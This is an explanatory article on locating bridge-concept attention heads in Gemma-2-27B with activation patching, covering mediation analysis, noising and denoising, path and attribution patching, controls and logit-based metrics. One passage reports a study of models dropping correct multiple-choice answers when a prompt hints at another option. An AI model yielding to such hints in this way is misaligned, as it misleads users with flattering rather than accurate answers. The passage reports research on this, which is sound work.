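# Locating bridge-concept attention heads by activation patching, and how far small head circuits explain factual recall

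## Attention heads, factual recall and the bridge concept

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Predicting well requires facts, and training stores many of them in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Factual recall means retrieving such a fact during prediction without an outside source. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain such behaviour from the network's internal computations; Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish it from work that observes only a model's outputs. Research on recall often focuses on attention heads, small units that copy information from one place in a text to another. The main tool in this research is activation patching, which runs a model on one text while replacing chosen internal values with those saved from another.

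The prompt "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," comes from *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025). Each complete pair names a city and then the capital of its country, so the fitting continuation is Ottawa. The prompt contains no instruction and doesn't mention Canada. Does a model need an internal representation of Canada to get from Oshawa to Ottawa, and if so, which of its parts supply it?

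### From prompt to answer

Gemma-2-27B, the main model in that study, is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, word fragments or punctuation marks. A preceding space can change where the cuts fall. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space but two ("R" and "alph") without one. An uncommon name like Oshawa may well take several tokens.

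The model then looks up a vector for each token, which has 4,608 numbers according to Google DeepMind's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum kept at that token's position. Each of the model's 46 layers contains 32 attention heads followed by an MLP layer, and each of these components reads the stream and adds its output back in. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one component adds stays there unless a later one subtracts it.

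The model predicts the next token from the stream at the last position, which here is the comma after Oshawa. The comma's own vector holds nothing about Canada. The basic reason for studying attention heads is that only they move information between positions, so anything the stream at the comma comes to contain about Oshawa, or about the pattern in the earlier pairs, must arrive through them.

For the current position $i$, a head adds to the stream

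$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices learned in training. The weights $a_{ij}$ fix where the head looks. To get them, the head forms a "query" vector from the stream at the current position and a "key" vector from the stream at every position up to and including that one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight, and the weights sum to one. The two matrices fix what the head copies. In Gemma-2-27B, $W_V$ squeezes the 4,608 numbers down to 128 and $W_O$ expands them again, so a head passes on a narrow extract of what it reads.

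An attention head computes where to attend separately from what to copy, and in small models this causes errors. Elhage and colleagues give the example of one head that makes the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. Such a head inevitably makes the mistaken phrase "keep … in bay" more likely too. This is because the words "in" and "at" affect how strongly the head attends to "keep", but not what it copies from it.

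A head at the comma might therefore attend to Oshawa and copy its country, its spelling, or just the fact that it is a city. By the middle of the network, earlier layers have added to the raw vector for the name, and "Canada" may already be part of the sum. A head that moves the country to the comma therefore need not have computed it.

MLP layers are one place where the model could work out the bridge concept. An MLP layer transforms the residual stream at one position without access to any other. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common reading of the layer as a key-value memory, in which each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector in proportion to its response. A neuron that responds to a pattern for Oshawa could in principle add a vector for Canada.

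After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the comma into logits, one raw score for each of the 256,128 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing. If Ottawa has a logit of 20 and Toronto 18 (invented figures), Ottawa is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. Gemma 2 also applies a smooth curve that keeps its final logits between −30 and 30. This preserves the order of the candidates but shrinks large gaps, so raw scores of 60 and 30 become roughly 29 and 23.

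A token's rank is its position in the vocabulary sorted by logit, highest first. Its reciprocal rank is one divided by its rank, so the top token scores 1, the tenth 0.1 and the thousandth 0.001. A token at rank 1,000 is still in the top half per cent of Gemma's vocabulary, but most of the tokens ranked below it would not appear in any sensible continuation.

Components only add to the stream, so its final value at the comma is the comma's own vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers at that position. Ferrando and colleagues show how to use this sum to split a token's logit into one share per component, though the split is only approximate for Gemma because of the squashing and some rescaling along the way. The shares measure only direct effects, so they aren't enough to identify which heads matter. A head that writes "Canada" into the stream might add nothing directly to the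 logit of "Ottawa" and still be indispensable, because a later component uses the country to produce its capital.

### Two hops and a bridge

Gemma picks up the city-to-capital game from the examples in the prompt, without specific training on it or any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples have to show what kind of answer should follow. In "Shenzhen, 86. Nantes, 33. Oshawa," the answer for Oshawa is Canada's telephone code instead of its capital. Two examples are rather few in practice. According to *Latent Concept Disentanglement*, Gemma-2-27B needs more examples for these puzzles than for ones that ask for a single fact, and reaches high accuracy at 20.

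The puzzles are harder because they chain two facts, that Oshawa is in Canada and that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) set out the standard vocabulary with a different example. "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" is a one-hop prompt. "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" is a two-hop prompt with the same answer, Lula. Stevie Wonder, whom the two-hop prompt never names, is the bridge entity. A relation $r_1$ leads from the source $e_1$ to the bridge $e_2 = r_1(e_1)$, and a relation $r_2$ leads from the bridge to the answer $e_3 = r_2(e_2)$. For the city prompt, $e_1$ is Oshawa, $e_2$ is Canada and $e_3$ is Ottawa. The bridge concept is whatever inside the model represents $e_2$.

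It is a hypothesis that the model represents $e_2$ at all. The model may compute "Canada" and then its capital, or it may link Oshawa directly to Ottawa. A direct link is plausible because the two cities are in the same province and many texts must mention both. It would also require only a simple mechanism. Elhage and colleagues showed that even a model with a single layer of heads and no MLP layers can learn that when B appears somewhere after A, C is more likely to come next. If A is Oshawa, B is the comma and C is Ottawa, the model can give the right answer without representing the country.

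The difference matters for model editing. Suppose Canada moved its capital to Winnipeg and someone edited that one fact in the model. A model that uses Canada as the bridge between city and capital should then give Winnipeg for Oshawa, Halifax and every other Canadian city. If the model instead stores a separate link from each city to the capital, the edit would leave those links unchanged. Yang and colleagues raise this concern about editing models fact by fact.

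The two routes can also run side by side. Yang and colleagues expect models to combine several pathways, from shallow matching of words that occur together to real multi-hop reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found such a mixture in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a two-step path through Texas coexisted with a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Whether a model uses the bridge may therefore have no yes-or-no answer, even for one prompt, and it is better to measure how much of the answer depends on the bridge.

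### Why correlation does not settle it

A head's output may differ by country, but that does not by itself show that the head supplies the bridge. For example, someone might record the output of one head at the final comma for hundreds of prompts and find that the outputs for Canadian cities resemble one another and differ from those for Japanese cities. Or they might train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the country from the head's output, and find that it is right in nearly every case.

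Decoding the country from a head's output is not enough to show that the head represents the country or that the model uses it. A city determines its country, so a flexible probe can learn which cities belong to which countries and decode the country from a head that merely copies the city's identity. The spelling of place names also gives hints about their country. Even if the head's output does represent the country, later layers may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats probing only as a way to suggest hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

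Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that a network can hold information it does not use. They trained a small vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, then compared what probes could read at each layer with what happened when they transplanted internal values between images. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from the positions of individual shapes with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting the values at those positions no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count from those positions poorly, but transplanting one shape's values from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. This is a toy task in a 12-layer image model, so it does not tell us how often the same thing happens in language models, but it does show that we cannot infer that a model uses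 information just because a probe can read it.

An intervention directly tests whether the model uses an internal value, because it changes that value and leaves the prompt alone. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features that represented Texas in the Dallas prompt and activated those for California, which they had identified from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered Sacramento. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a shortcut from Dallas to Austin can't explain the new answer. A later part of the model must have used the features for the state to produce its capital.

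Even an intervention needs carefully chosen prompts. Suppose copying a head's output from the Oshawa prompt into a run on a similar prompt ending in Florence changes the answer from Rome to Ottawa. The head's output affects the answer, but it could carry either "Canada" or "Ottawa" itself. To distinguish the two, one can take the output from a prompt about something else, such as the one with telephone codes, where the correct answer for Oshawa is a number. If the Florence run now produces Ottawa, the output probably carried the country, since Ottawa was not the answer to the other prompt. The search for bridge-concept heads in Gemma 2 uses this design.

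### Circuits, and how small is sparse

Showing that a head matters does not show that it explains the behaviour, since other components may matter as much. Claims to explain a behaviour usually concern a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components, with or without the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out the behaviour.

Definitions of a circuit vary in strictness. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) uses one of the strictest, defining a circuit as the smallest part of the model that is both sufficient for a task (performance survives when everything else is disabled) and necessary for it (performance collapses when the circuit is disabled). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) requires only a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance, and acknowledges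 that the set found depends on the method used to find it. A group of heads could easily meet the looser definition but not the strict one.

"Sparse" means that the circuit is much smaller than the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) writes this as $|C_V| \ll |M_V|$, where $|C_V|$ is the number of components in the circuit and $|M_V|$ is the number in the model, and sets no fixed cutoff. Gemma-2-27B has 1,472 heads, with 32 in each of its 46 layers. Neighbouring heads share their key and value matrices in pairs, so an experimenter who treats each pair as a unit has 736 units to search. A circuit of fifteen heads would contain about one per cent of the 1,472 heads, which most people would call sparse.

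But a count of heads leaves out most of the network. The dimensions in *Gemma 2* imply that attention heads hold only about a tenth of the parameters outside the token vectors, and MLP layers hold nearly all the rest. Fifteen heads are therefore a tiny part of the model, and listing them doesn't rule out that other parts also help it get from Oshawa to Ottawa. Saying that those few heads explain the recall would require further evidence.

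## How an activation is patched from one prompt into another

Activation patching needs two prompts. The donor prompt supplies an internal value, and the experimenter writes that value into the model's run on the receiving prompt. In one pair from *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, the donor is the telephone-code prompt that ends in Oshawa, and the receiving prompt is "Lausanne, Bern. Okinawa, Tokyo. Florence,". If some head carries "Canada" in the donor run, writing its output into the Florence run should push the model from Rome towards Ottawa. The search for such a head goes as follows:

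1. Run the model on the donor prompt and save the output of every attention head at the last position, the comma after Oshawa.
2. Run the model on the receiving prompt without interfering, and record the logits.
3. Run the receiving prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen head at the last position, replace its output with the one saved from the donor run. Let everything after that point run as usual.
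4. Compare the logits from steps 2 and 3, for instance by how much Ottawa has gained on Rome.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other head, patching one at a time.
6. Repeat the whole sweep on more prompt pairs and average the scores.

Heads can't attend to later positions, so a patch at the last position doesn't change activations anywhere else in the prompt. At the last position, the heads and MLP layers after the patched head receive the altered residual stream, and they may add to the change, partly cancel it or be unaffected by it. Unlike a head's direct contribution to the logit, the score in step 4 includes these indirect effects.

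The method is simple but needs many runs. Patching each of Gemma-2-27B's 736 pairs of heads on 100 prompt pairs would take 73,600 runs. *Latent Concept Disentanglement* reports about 160 hours of computing on two H200 GPUs for all its experiments on large models.

### Where in the head the swap happens

The swap can take place just before the matrix $W_O$ expands a head's result to the width of the residual stream. The value at that point is

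$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V$$

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) overwrites $z_i$, which in Gemma-2-27B is a list of 128 numbers. Overwriting the head's full output, $h_i = z_i W_O$, would have the same effect, since $W_O$ is the same in both runs. Either swap transfers the combined result of where the head attended and what it copied, so a strong effect doesn't show which of the two caused it.

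Heads in Gemma 2 share their keys and values in pairs, so patching a key or a value changes two heads at once. Wessel avoids this by patching $z_i$, which belongs to a single head. *Latent Concept Disentanglement* instead patches Gemma-2-27B's heads in these pairs, and reports that this tends to produce stronger effects than patching them singly. Perhaps the two heads in a pair often carry overlapping information, so that when only one is patched, the other still passes on "Italy". But replacing two outputs would probably have a larger effect than replacing one in any case, and the score for a pair does not show which head caused the effect.

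### What a patch measures

The theory behind the method comes from causal mediation analysis, which Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They explain it with Judea Pearl's example of a drug that acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The aspirin is a mediator because part of the drug's effect on the disease runs through it. In a language model, the change of prompt corresponds to the drug, and a head can correspond to the aspirin.

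Write $Y(p, m)$ for the measured output when the model runs on prompt $p$ with the head's output set to its value on prompt $m$. With $r$ for the receiving prompt and $d$ for the donor, there are three effects:

$$\text{total} = Y(d,d) - Y(r,r)$$
$$\text{indirect} = Y(r,d) - Y(r,r)$$
$$\text{direct} = Y(d,r) - Y(r,r)$$

The total effect is the change in the output when the whole prompt changes. The indirect effect is the change when only the head changes, as in step 3. The direct effect is the change when the prompt changes but the head keeps its old value. ("Direct" here means bypassing the head. A head's direct effect on a logit is a different quantity, the amount the head adds without going through later components.) An experimenter can run the model under all four combinations of old or new prompt and old or new head value, whereas a medical trial can't observe the same patient both with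 and without the drug.

Vig and colleagues used the method to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", one GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13. The total effect, the proportional change in this ratio, was more than 90. They then measured how much of such effects passed through particular neurons and heads.

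In a non-linear network, the total effect need not equal the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Vig and colleagues therefore called it surprising that the sum held approximately in their models. *Latent Concept Disentanglement* assumes that it holds, and infers a strong direct effect from a weak indirect one. But suppose the output changes only if the head's value and some other value both change. Changing either alone then does nothing, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, however large the total effect is. A low patching score is therefore weak evidence that the model can do without a head.

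The bridge experiment also differs from the textbook case in that Ottawa is not the right answer to either prompt, since the donor prompt's answer is a telephone code. Patching one head may make Ottawa likely even if switching the whole prompt does not, so the indirect effect on Ottawa can be larger than the total effect.

### Noising and denoising

Much of the literature calls the prompt on which the model shows the behaviour under study "clean" and the other prompt "corrupted". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the patch matters. Denoising copies clean values into the corrupted run to test which are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted values into the clean run to test which clean values are necessary for the behaviour.

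They illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit of three components, A, B and C, of which only C feeds the output. In the first case, C works only if A and B are both right (an AND gate). Both are wrong in the corrupted run, so C still fails if only one of them is restored. Restoring C itself brings the behaviour back, so denoising finds only C. In the clean run A and B are both right, and corrupting either one breaks C, so noising finds all three components.

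Now suppose C needs only one of the two inputs (an OR gate). Restoring either A or B in the corrupted run is enough, so denoising finds both inputs. Noising only one of them in the clean run changes nothing, because the other is still correct.

| Circuit | Denoising one component finds | Noising one component finds |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C | A, B, C |
| C = A OR B | A, B, C | C |

Both kinds of gate could occur in the capital puzzle. Producing "Ottawa" plausibly takes two inputs, the country (Canada) and the kind of answer wanted (a capital), which makes an AND gate. The corrupted Florence prompt already asks for a capital, so a patched head need only supply the country. If the corrupted prompt were wrong on both counts, restoring the country alone would have no effect. More generally, Nanda argues in *Attribution Patching* that patching a single component works best when the two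 prompts differ in one key feature and share everything that feature combines with.

An OR gate would arise if two heads each brought the country to the last position, or if a backup head took over whenever the usual one failed. Noising either head alone might then have no effect, even if the model needed at least one of them.

Denoising results are also easy to misread when the patched component is late in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps. Denoising the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing.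 A head that passes the denoising test may likewise be relaying a country that earlier layers identified.

The bridge patch has a different role for each answer. For Rome, it is a noising patch, because it removes whatever the head had contributed about Italy. For Ottawa, it resembles a denoising patch, because it tests whether the head's output is enough to bring in Canada. A rise in Ottawa's score is better evidence than a fall in Rome's, because a patch that simply damages the run could also lower Rome's score but would rarely favour the capital of the donor's country. Even if one head's output is enough to bring in the country, other heads may normally carry it too.

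### The choice of prompts

Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A patch from "The Louvre is in" traces where the model handles the landmark and recalls its location. A patch from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" traces where the model represents the language, but may miss the components that recall facts, because they could be doing the same thing in both prompts. To trace which attribute the model is looking up, they suggest keeping the Colosseum in both prompts and asking for its city in one and its country in the other.

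Patching does not reveal how a model processes what the two prompts have in common. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two people, but not one that detects that the answer should be a country. Similarly, a head that detects the alternating pattern of the city puzzles might be essential to solving them but score zero, because both prompts have the pattern.

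With the telephone-code donor, a head that holds only the finished answer does not score, but a head that copies the city's identity still can, because later layers could compute the capital from it. Patching from a different city in the same country doesn't rule out such a head, since that city would also lead to Ottawa.

The choice of which word to change in a prompt can matter as much. A standard test case is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the language model GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the end. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they changed only the second "John". When they changed the first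 "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompts that differ narrowly when exploring what each component tracks. To confirm a finished hypothesis, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle. In both cases the result holds only for the kinds of prompt used.

### Noise in place of a second prompt

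Early patching work on factual recall often used only one prompt. Experimenters added random Gaussian noise to the vectors of the key words, then restored clean values to see which ones recovered the answer. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with token replacement, which replaces the key words with similar ones of equal length, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. They corrupted the subject of each sentence, either with noise or by replacing its tokens, then restored the outputs of several neighbouring MLP layers at the subject's last token. When they restored a window of five layers at a time, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise but barely did with token replacement. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. An experimenter using noise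 would have concluded that a particular stretch of MLP layers was crucial to recall, but token replacement would have given much less reason to think so.

Token replacement and noise picked out different heads on the "John and Mary" task. With the probability of the right name as the measure, token replacement detected one of the three name movers and three of the four heads that steer them. Noise detected no name movers and only two of the steering heads, but it did detect a head that spots repeated names, which token replacement missed.

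This is probably because noise produces inputs unlike the model's training data. On clean prompts, the name movers placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, their attention was split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the steering heads then recovered only about half of the lost performance, compared with all of it after token replacement. Zhang and Nanda do not call the results from noise illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak. They still recommend token replacement wherever possible, and in 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that noise had seen little recent use.

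The Gemma experiment avoids noisy inputs by using two ordinary prompts, but patching can still create unusual internal states. During the patched run, the residual stream may hold traces of both Florence and Canada, a combination that would rarely occur in normal use.

### Following a path, and estimating with gradients

An ordinary patch shows that a head matters but not which later components use its output. Path patching measures how one component, the sender, affects the answer through another, the receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* first saves the values from both prompts. It then runs the receiving prompt with the sender's output replaced and every other head frozen at its ordinary value, while the MLP layers are recomputed, and records the value this produces at the receiver. Finally, it runs the receiving prompt again with only the receiver set to that value. Any change in the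 answer must have travelled from the sender to the receiver without passing through another head, though it may have passed through MLP layers. If the receiver is the end of the residual stream, the result is the sender's effect on the logits, excluding any effect through later heads.

Path patching can separate two arrangements that look alike under ordinary patching. Head A may affect the answer only through head B, or it may affect the answer directly while B reads from A and adjusts the signal's strength. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the technique into a formal way of stating and testing claims about which paths carry a behaviour.

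Finer questions need more runs. Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all of these effects from two forward runs and one backward run, in which the computer works out how sensitive the measured output $Y$ is to each internal value $a$:

$$\Delta Y \approx (a_d - a_r) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_r}$$

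Here $a_d$ and $a_r$ are the values in the donor and receiving runs. The formula approximates the network as linear near the receiving run. Nanda estimates that it is about 30,000 times faster in the GPT-2 XL example.

In tests on GPT-2 small, attribution patching estimated the real effects well for the outputs of single heads, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. The estimates can also be wrong where a response is nearly flat at the starting point. For example, if an attention weight begins near zero and the patch would take it close to one, the gradient at the start is almost useless for predicting the change. Nanda therefore recommends using attribution patching to draw up a shortlist of heads, then running full patching on those. The second stage removes heads that were shortlisted by mistake, but it cannot recover an important head that was left out. For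 a search over heads at one position, as in Gemma, full patching is practical and the shortcut is hardly necessary.

### Control patches

A sweep over hundreds of heads will produce some high scores by chance. To account for this, Wessel randomly flips the signs of each head's scores across all the prompt pairs 5,000 times, each time recording the highest average that any head reaches. A head counts as significant only if its original average is higher than 95% of these recorded values.

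This test rules out luck, but it does not show that the effect is specific to one head, because overwriting almost any part of a network could change the answer. It also does not show what information the head carried. Wessel uses a separate control for each of these problems. Wessel's task is to complete patterns of three arbitrary words in which the third repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Gemma 2-2B, a smaller relative of Gemma-2-27B, gets 17% of ABA patterns right after one example and 99% after ten. Wessel copied the outputs of selected heads from runs with ten examples into runs with one, and accuracy on ABA patterns rose to 88%.

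The first control patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit, at the same positions. This lowered accuracy from 17% to 9% in Gemma 2-2B, but raised it from about 60% to 67% on the same task in Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. Random patches evidently affect accuracy, so the result for the chosen heads needs to be compared with both the random patch and the unpatched run. The 88% accuracy reached by patching the chosen heads is well above both.

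The second control uses a shuffled-token donor, which follows the same rule as the original donor but has entirely different words, so it can't supply the answer itself. Any improvement that remains must come from information that does not depend on the particular words. Wessel applied this control to the heads that seem to carry the rule. In Gemma 2-2B, accuracy on ABA patterns was 70.5% with the matching donor and 54% with the shuffled one, so some of what these heads carry is specific to the words. In Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy was 83% with both. By Wessel's stated criterion, the effect counts as the circuit's only if the matching donor beats both controls. The Llama heads strictly fail this criterion, but Wessel reasonably takes the tie as a sign that they carry the rule in abstract form. The shuffled donor is therefore useful mainly for finding out what the heads transmit, rather than for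 passing or failing them. The telephone-code donor serves a similar purpose in the bridge experiment.

Patching random heads can also show that a claim is too specific. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that give up a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt adds a hint such as "I think the answer is B." They patched the outputs of chosen heads from runs without the hint into runs with it. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the eight best heads reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. This gap is strong evidence that the chosen heads matter.

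Their closer analysis of the smaller Gemma-2-2b gave less clear results. They distinguished "reader" heads, which attend mainly to the letter of the suggested option, from "writer" heads, which are generally in later layers and usually attend most strongly elsewhere. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 changed answers, but only 1 when three writers were frozen at the values they had under the hint. Patching three random heads from the same range of layers reversed 10 answers, and 3 with the writers frozen. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the writers pass on the influence of other heads too, so the path is not specific to the readers. The readers also reversed only seven more answers than one random trio, which is too small a difference to show much about what makes them special.

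The random trio was a demanding control because it came from the same layers as the circuit. Heads drawn from the whole network would include many from the earliest and latest layers, which may matter little to the task and so make any chosen set look good by comparison. Patching every head individually already allows a comparison with other heads in the same layers. For a group of bridge heads, the fair comparison is with enough random groups of the same size from nearby layers to show how much their effects vary.

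## What changes in logits and ranks show

Every patched run produces a new logit for each token in the vocabulary, which the experimenter has to reduce to a few numbers that measure how far the answer has moved. For example, the experimenter might take a head's output from a telephone-code prompt ending in Oshawa and patch it into a capital prompt ending in Sydney. The correct answer to the capital prompt is Canberra, but a head that carries "Canada" should move the model towards Ottawa. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* calls Ottawa the type-corrected answer because it combines the donor prompt's bridge concept with the kind of answer the receiving prompt asks for.

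Most measures use only the first token of an answer, which can mislead when several answers share that token, as New Delhi and New York do. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how language models compare numbers, counts a patch as successful if the next token is the right leading digit, and acknowledges that this counts some mixed answers as successes. For its ablations, it checks the whole number instead.

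### The logit difference and its two scales

The most common measure is the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of a rival:

$$D = z_{\text{Canberra}} - z_{\text{Ottawa}} = \ln \frac{p_{\text{Canberra}}}{p_{\text{Ottawa}}}$$

The second form follows from the softmax formula. A difference of 8 means that Canberra is about 3,000 times as probable as Ottawa.

Subtracting one logit from the other cancels anything that raises or lowers both equally. A head that boosts every capital city equally helps the model to answer but not to choose a country, so it doesn't change $D$. Zhang and Nanda recommend the measure for this reason. Heimersheim and Nanda add that it suits transformers because their components add to the residual stream. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the difference whatever the other heads do, whereas its effect on the probability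 depends on all of them. In Gemma 2 the head's contribution to the difference is only roughly independent of the other heads, because the model squashes its final logits with a curve. When there are more than two candidates, an experimenter can subtract an average. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) has ten possible answers, and takes the logit of the original one minus the mean logit of the other nine.

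A shift of 2 logits means more on a prompt where the model starts with a lead of 3 than on one where it starts with a lead of 12, so researchers usually rescale the difference. The usual score for denoising is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The score is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean run's preference, but it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. *A Implies B* (2024), an earlier study of logic puzzles by some of the researchers behind the Gemma experiment, uses this scale. In that study, a score of 1 means that the patched run favours the donor prompt's answer as strongly as the donor run does.

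For the capital puzzles they changed to a different score, which they call the logit-difference variation:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{\Delta_{\text{norm}} - \Delta_{\text{patched}}}{\Delta_{\text{norm}}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is the average of $D$ over all prompts without a patch, and $\Delta_{\text{patched}}$ is its average with the patch. A variation of 1 requires $\Delta_{\text{patched}} = 0$, so the two answers are tied on average. The average preference flips to Ottawa only when the variation is above 1.

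The two scales are easy to confuse. Suppose the donor is an ordinary capital prompt ending in Oshawa, which puts Ottawa's logit 8 above Canberra's, while the Sydney prompt puts Canberra's 8 above Ottawa's. A patch that transfers the donor's logit difference in full scores 1 on the usual scale but 2 as a variation. A variation of 0.9 is therefore only 45% of the way to Ottawa, not 90%, and Canberra's logit is still slightly higher.

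The usual scale uses a run in which Ottawa is the right answer to define 1. A telephone-code donor doesn't provide such a run, which is probably why the Gemma experiment divides by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ alone. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* has the same problem because its target isn't an answer to its clean prompt either. It keeps the usual formula but warns that a full effect may not score 1.

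### When damage looks like success

An answer can lose its lead over a rival token because the rival's logit rises or because its own falls, and the logit difference doesn't distinguish between the two. In the invented numbers below, 398 other tokens have logits spread between 10 and 13, and neither patch changes them.

| Run | Canberra | Ottawa | Difference | Variation | Rank of Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
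| Unpatched | 18 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 400 |
| Patch A | 13 | 14 | −1 | 1.125 | 1 |
| Patch B | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0.875 | 400 |

The variation for patch A is (8 + 1) / 8 = 1.125, and for patch B it is (8 − 1) / 8 = 0.875, so the two heads would rank close together by this score. But patch A raised Ottawa's logit by 4 and made it the top answer, as patching in a head that carries "Canada" should. Patch B only lowered Canberra's logit and left Ottawa's unchanged, so the model would now answer with a token other than the two capitals.

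Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this kind of false positive. The unpatched model puts one answer far ahead, so any damage that makes its output more uniform will hurt that answer most. A patch that made all the logits equal would give a difference of 0 and a variation of exactly 1 without transferring anything about Canada. Flattening can't take the score above 1, so higher scores are better evidence but not proof. A patch that lowered Canberra to 9 and left Ottawa at 10 would score 1.125, the same as patch A.

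The two patches in the table have different effects on Ottawa's rank. Patch A moves Ottawa from 400th place to first, which raises its reciprocal rank from 0.0025 to 1. Patch B leaves the reciprocal rank at 0.0025. *Latent Concept Disentanglement* reports ranks to check that a patch boosts the type-corrected answer.

But damage can also improve a rank. If patch B had also pushed the 398 other tokens below 10, Ottawa would have risen to second place without any change in its own logit. Looking at each answer's logit separately as well would reveal this. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary first prevents a general rise from being mistaken for a gain by Ottawa, since adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the output.

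### What ranks miss

How much a change in logit affects a token's rank depends on how close the other tokens' logits are. Far down the list, thousands of tokens may have almost the same logit, so a gain of half a logit could move Ottawa from 4,000th place to 1,000th. Near the top, the gaps can be wide. If Canberra is first and Ottawa is second, 8 logits behind, a patch that closes 7 of the 8 leaves Ottawa in second place. The reciprocal rank changes very little when Ottawa moves from 4,000th to 1,000th (0.00025 to 0.001), but it doubles when Ottawa moves from second to first (0.5 to 1), even if the logits changed only slightly.

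Any cut-off makes this worse. If success means reaching the top ten, a patch that moves a token from 11th place to 10th succeeds, and one that moves it from 5,000th to 11th fails.

The most serious problem arises when several heads contribute to the same answer. Suppose each of three heads can close 3 logits of the 8-logit gap between Canberra and Ottawa. Patching any one of them alone doesn't change the top answer, so a search by accuracy would discard all three. If the experimenter patches them cumulatively, the gap shrinks to 5, then to 2, and Ottawa becomes the top answer only when the third head is added. The whole change in accuracy is then attributed to that head, although any of the three could have been last. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous measures when searching for components. Accuracy and rank are better for testing a finished hypothesis, when the aim is to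 find out whether the model gives the right answer.

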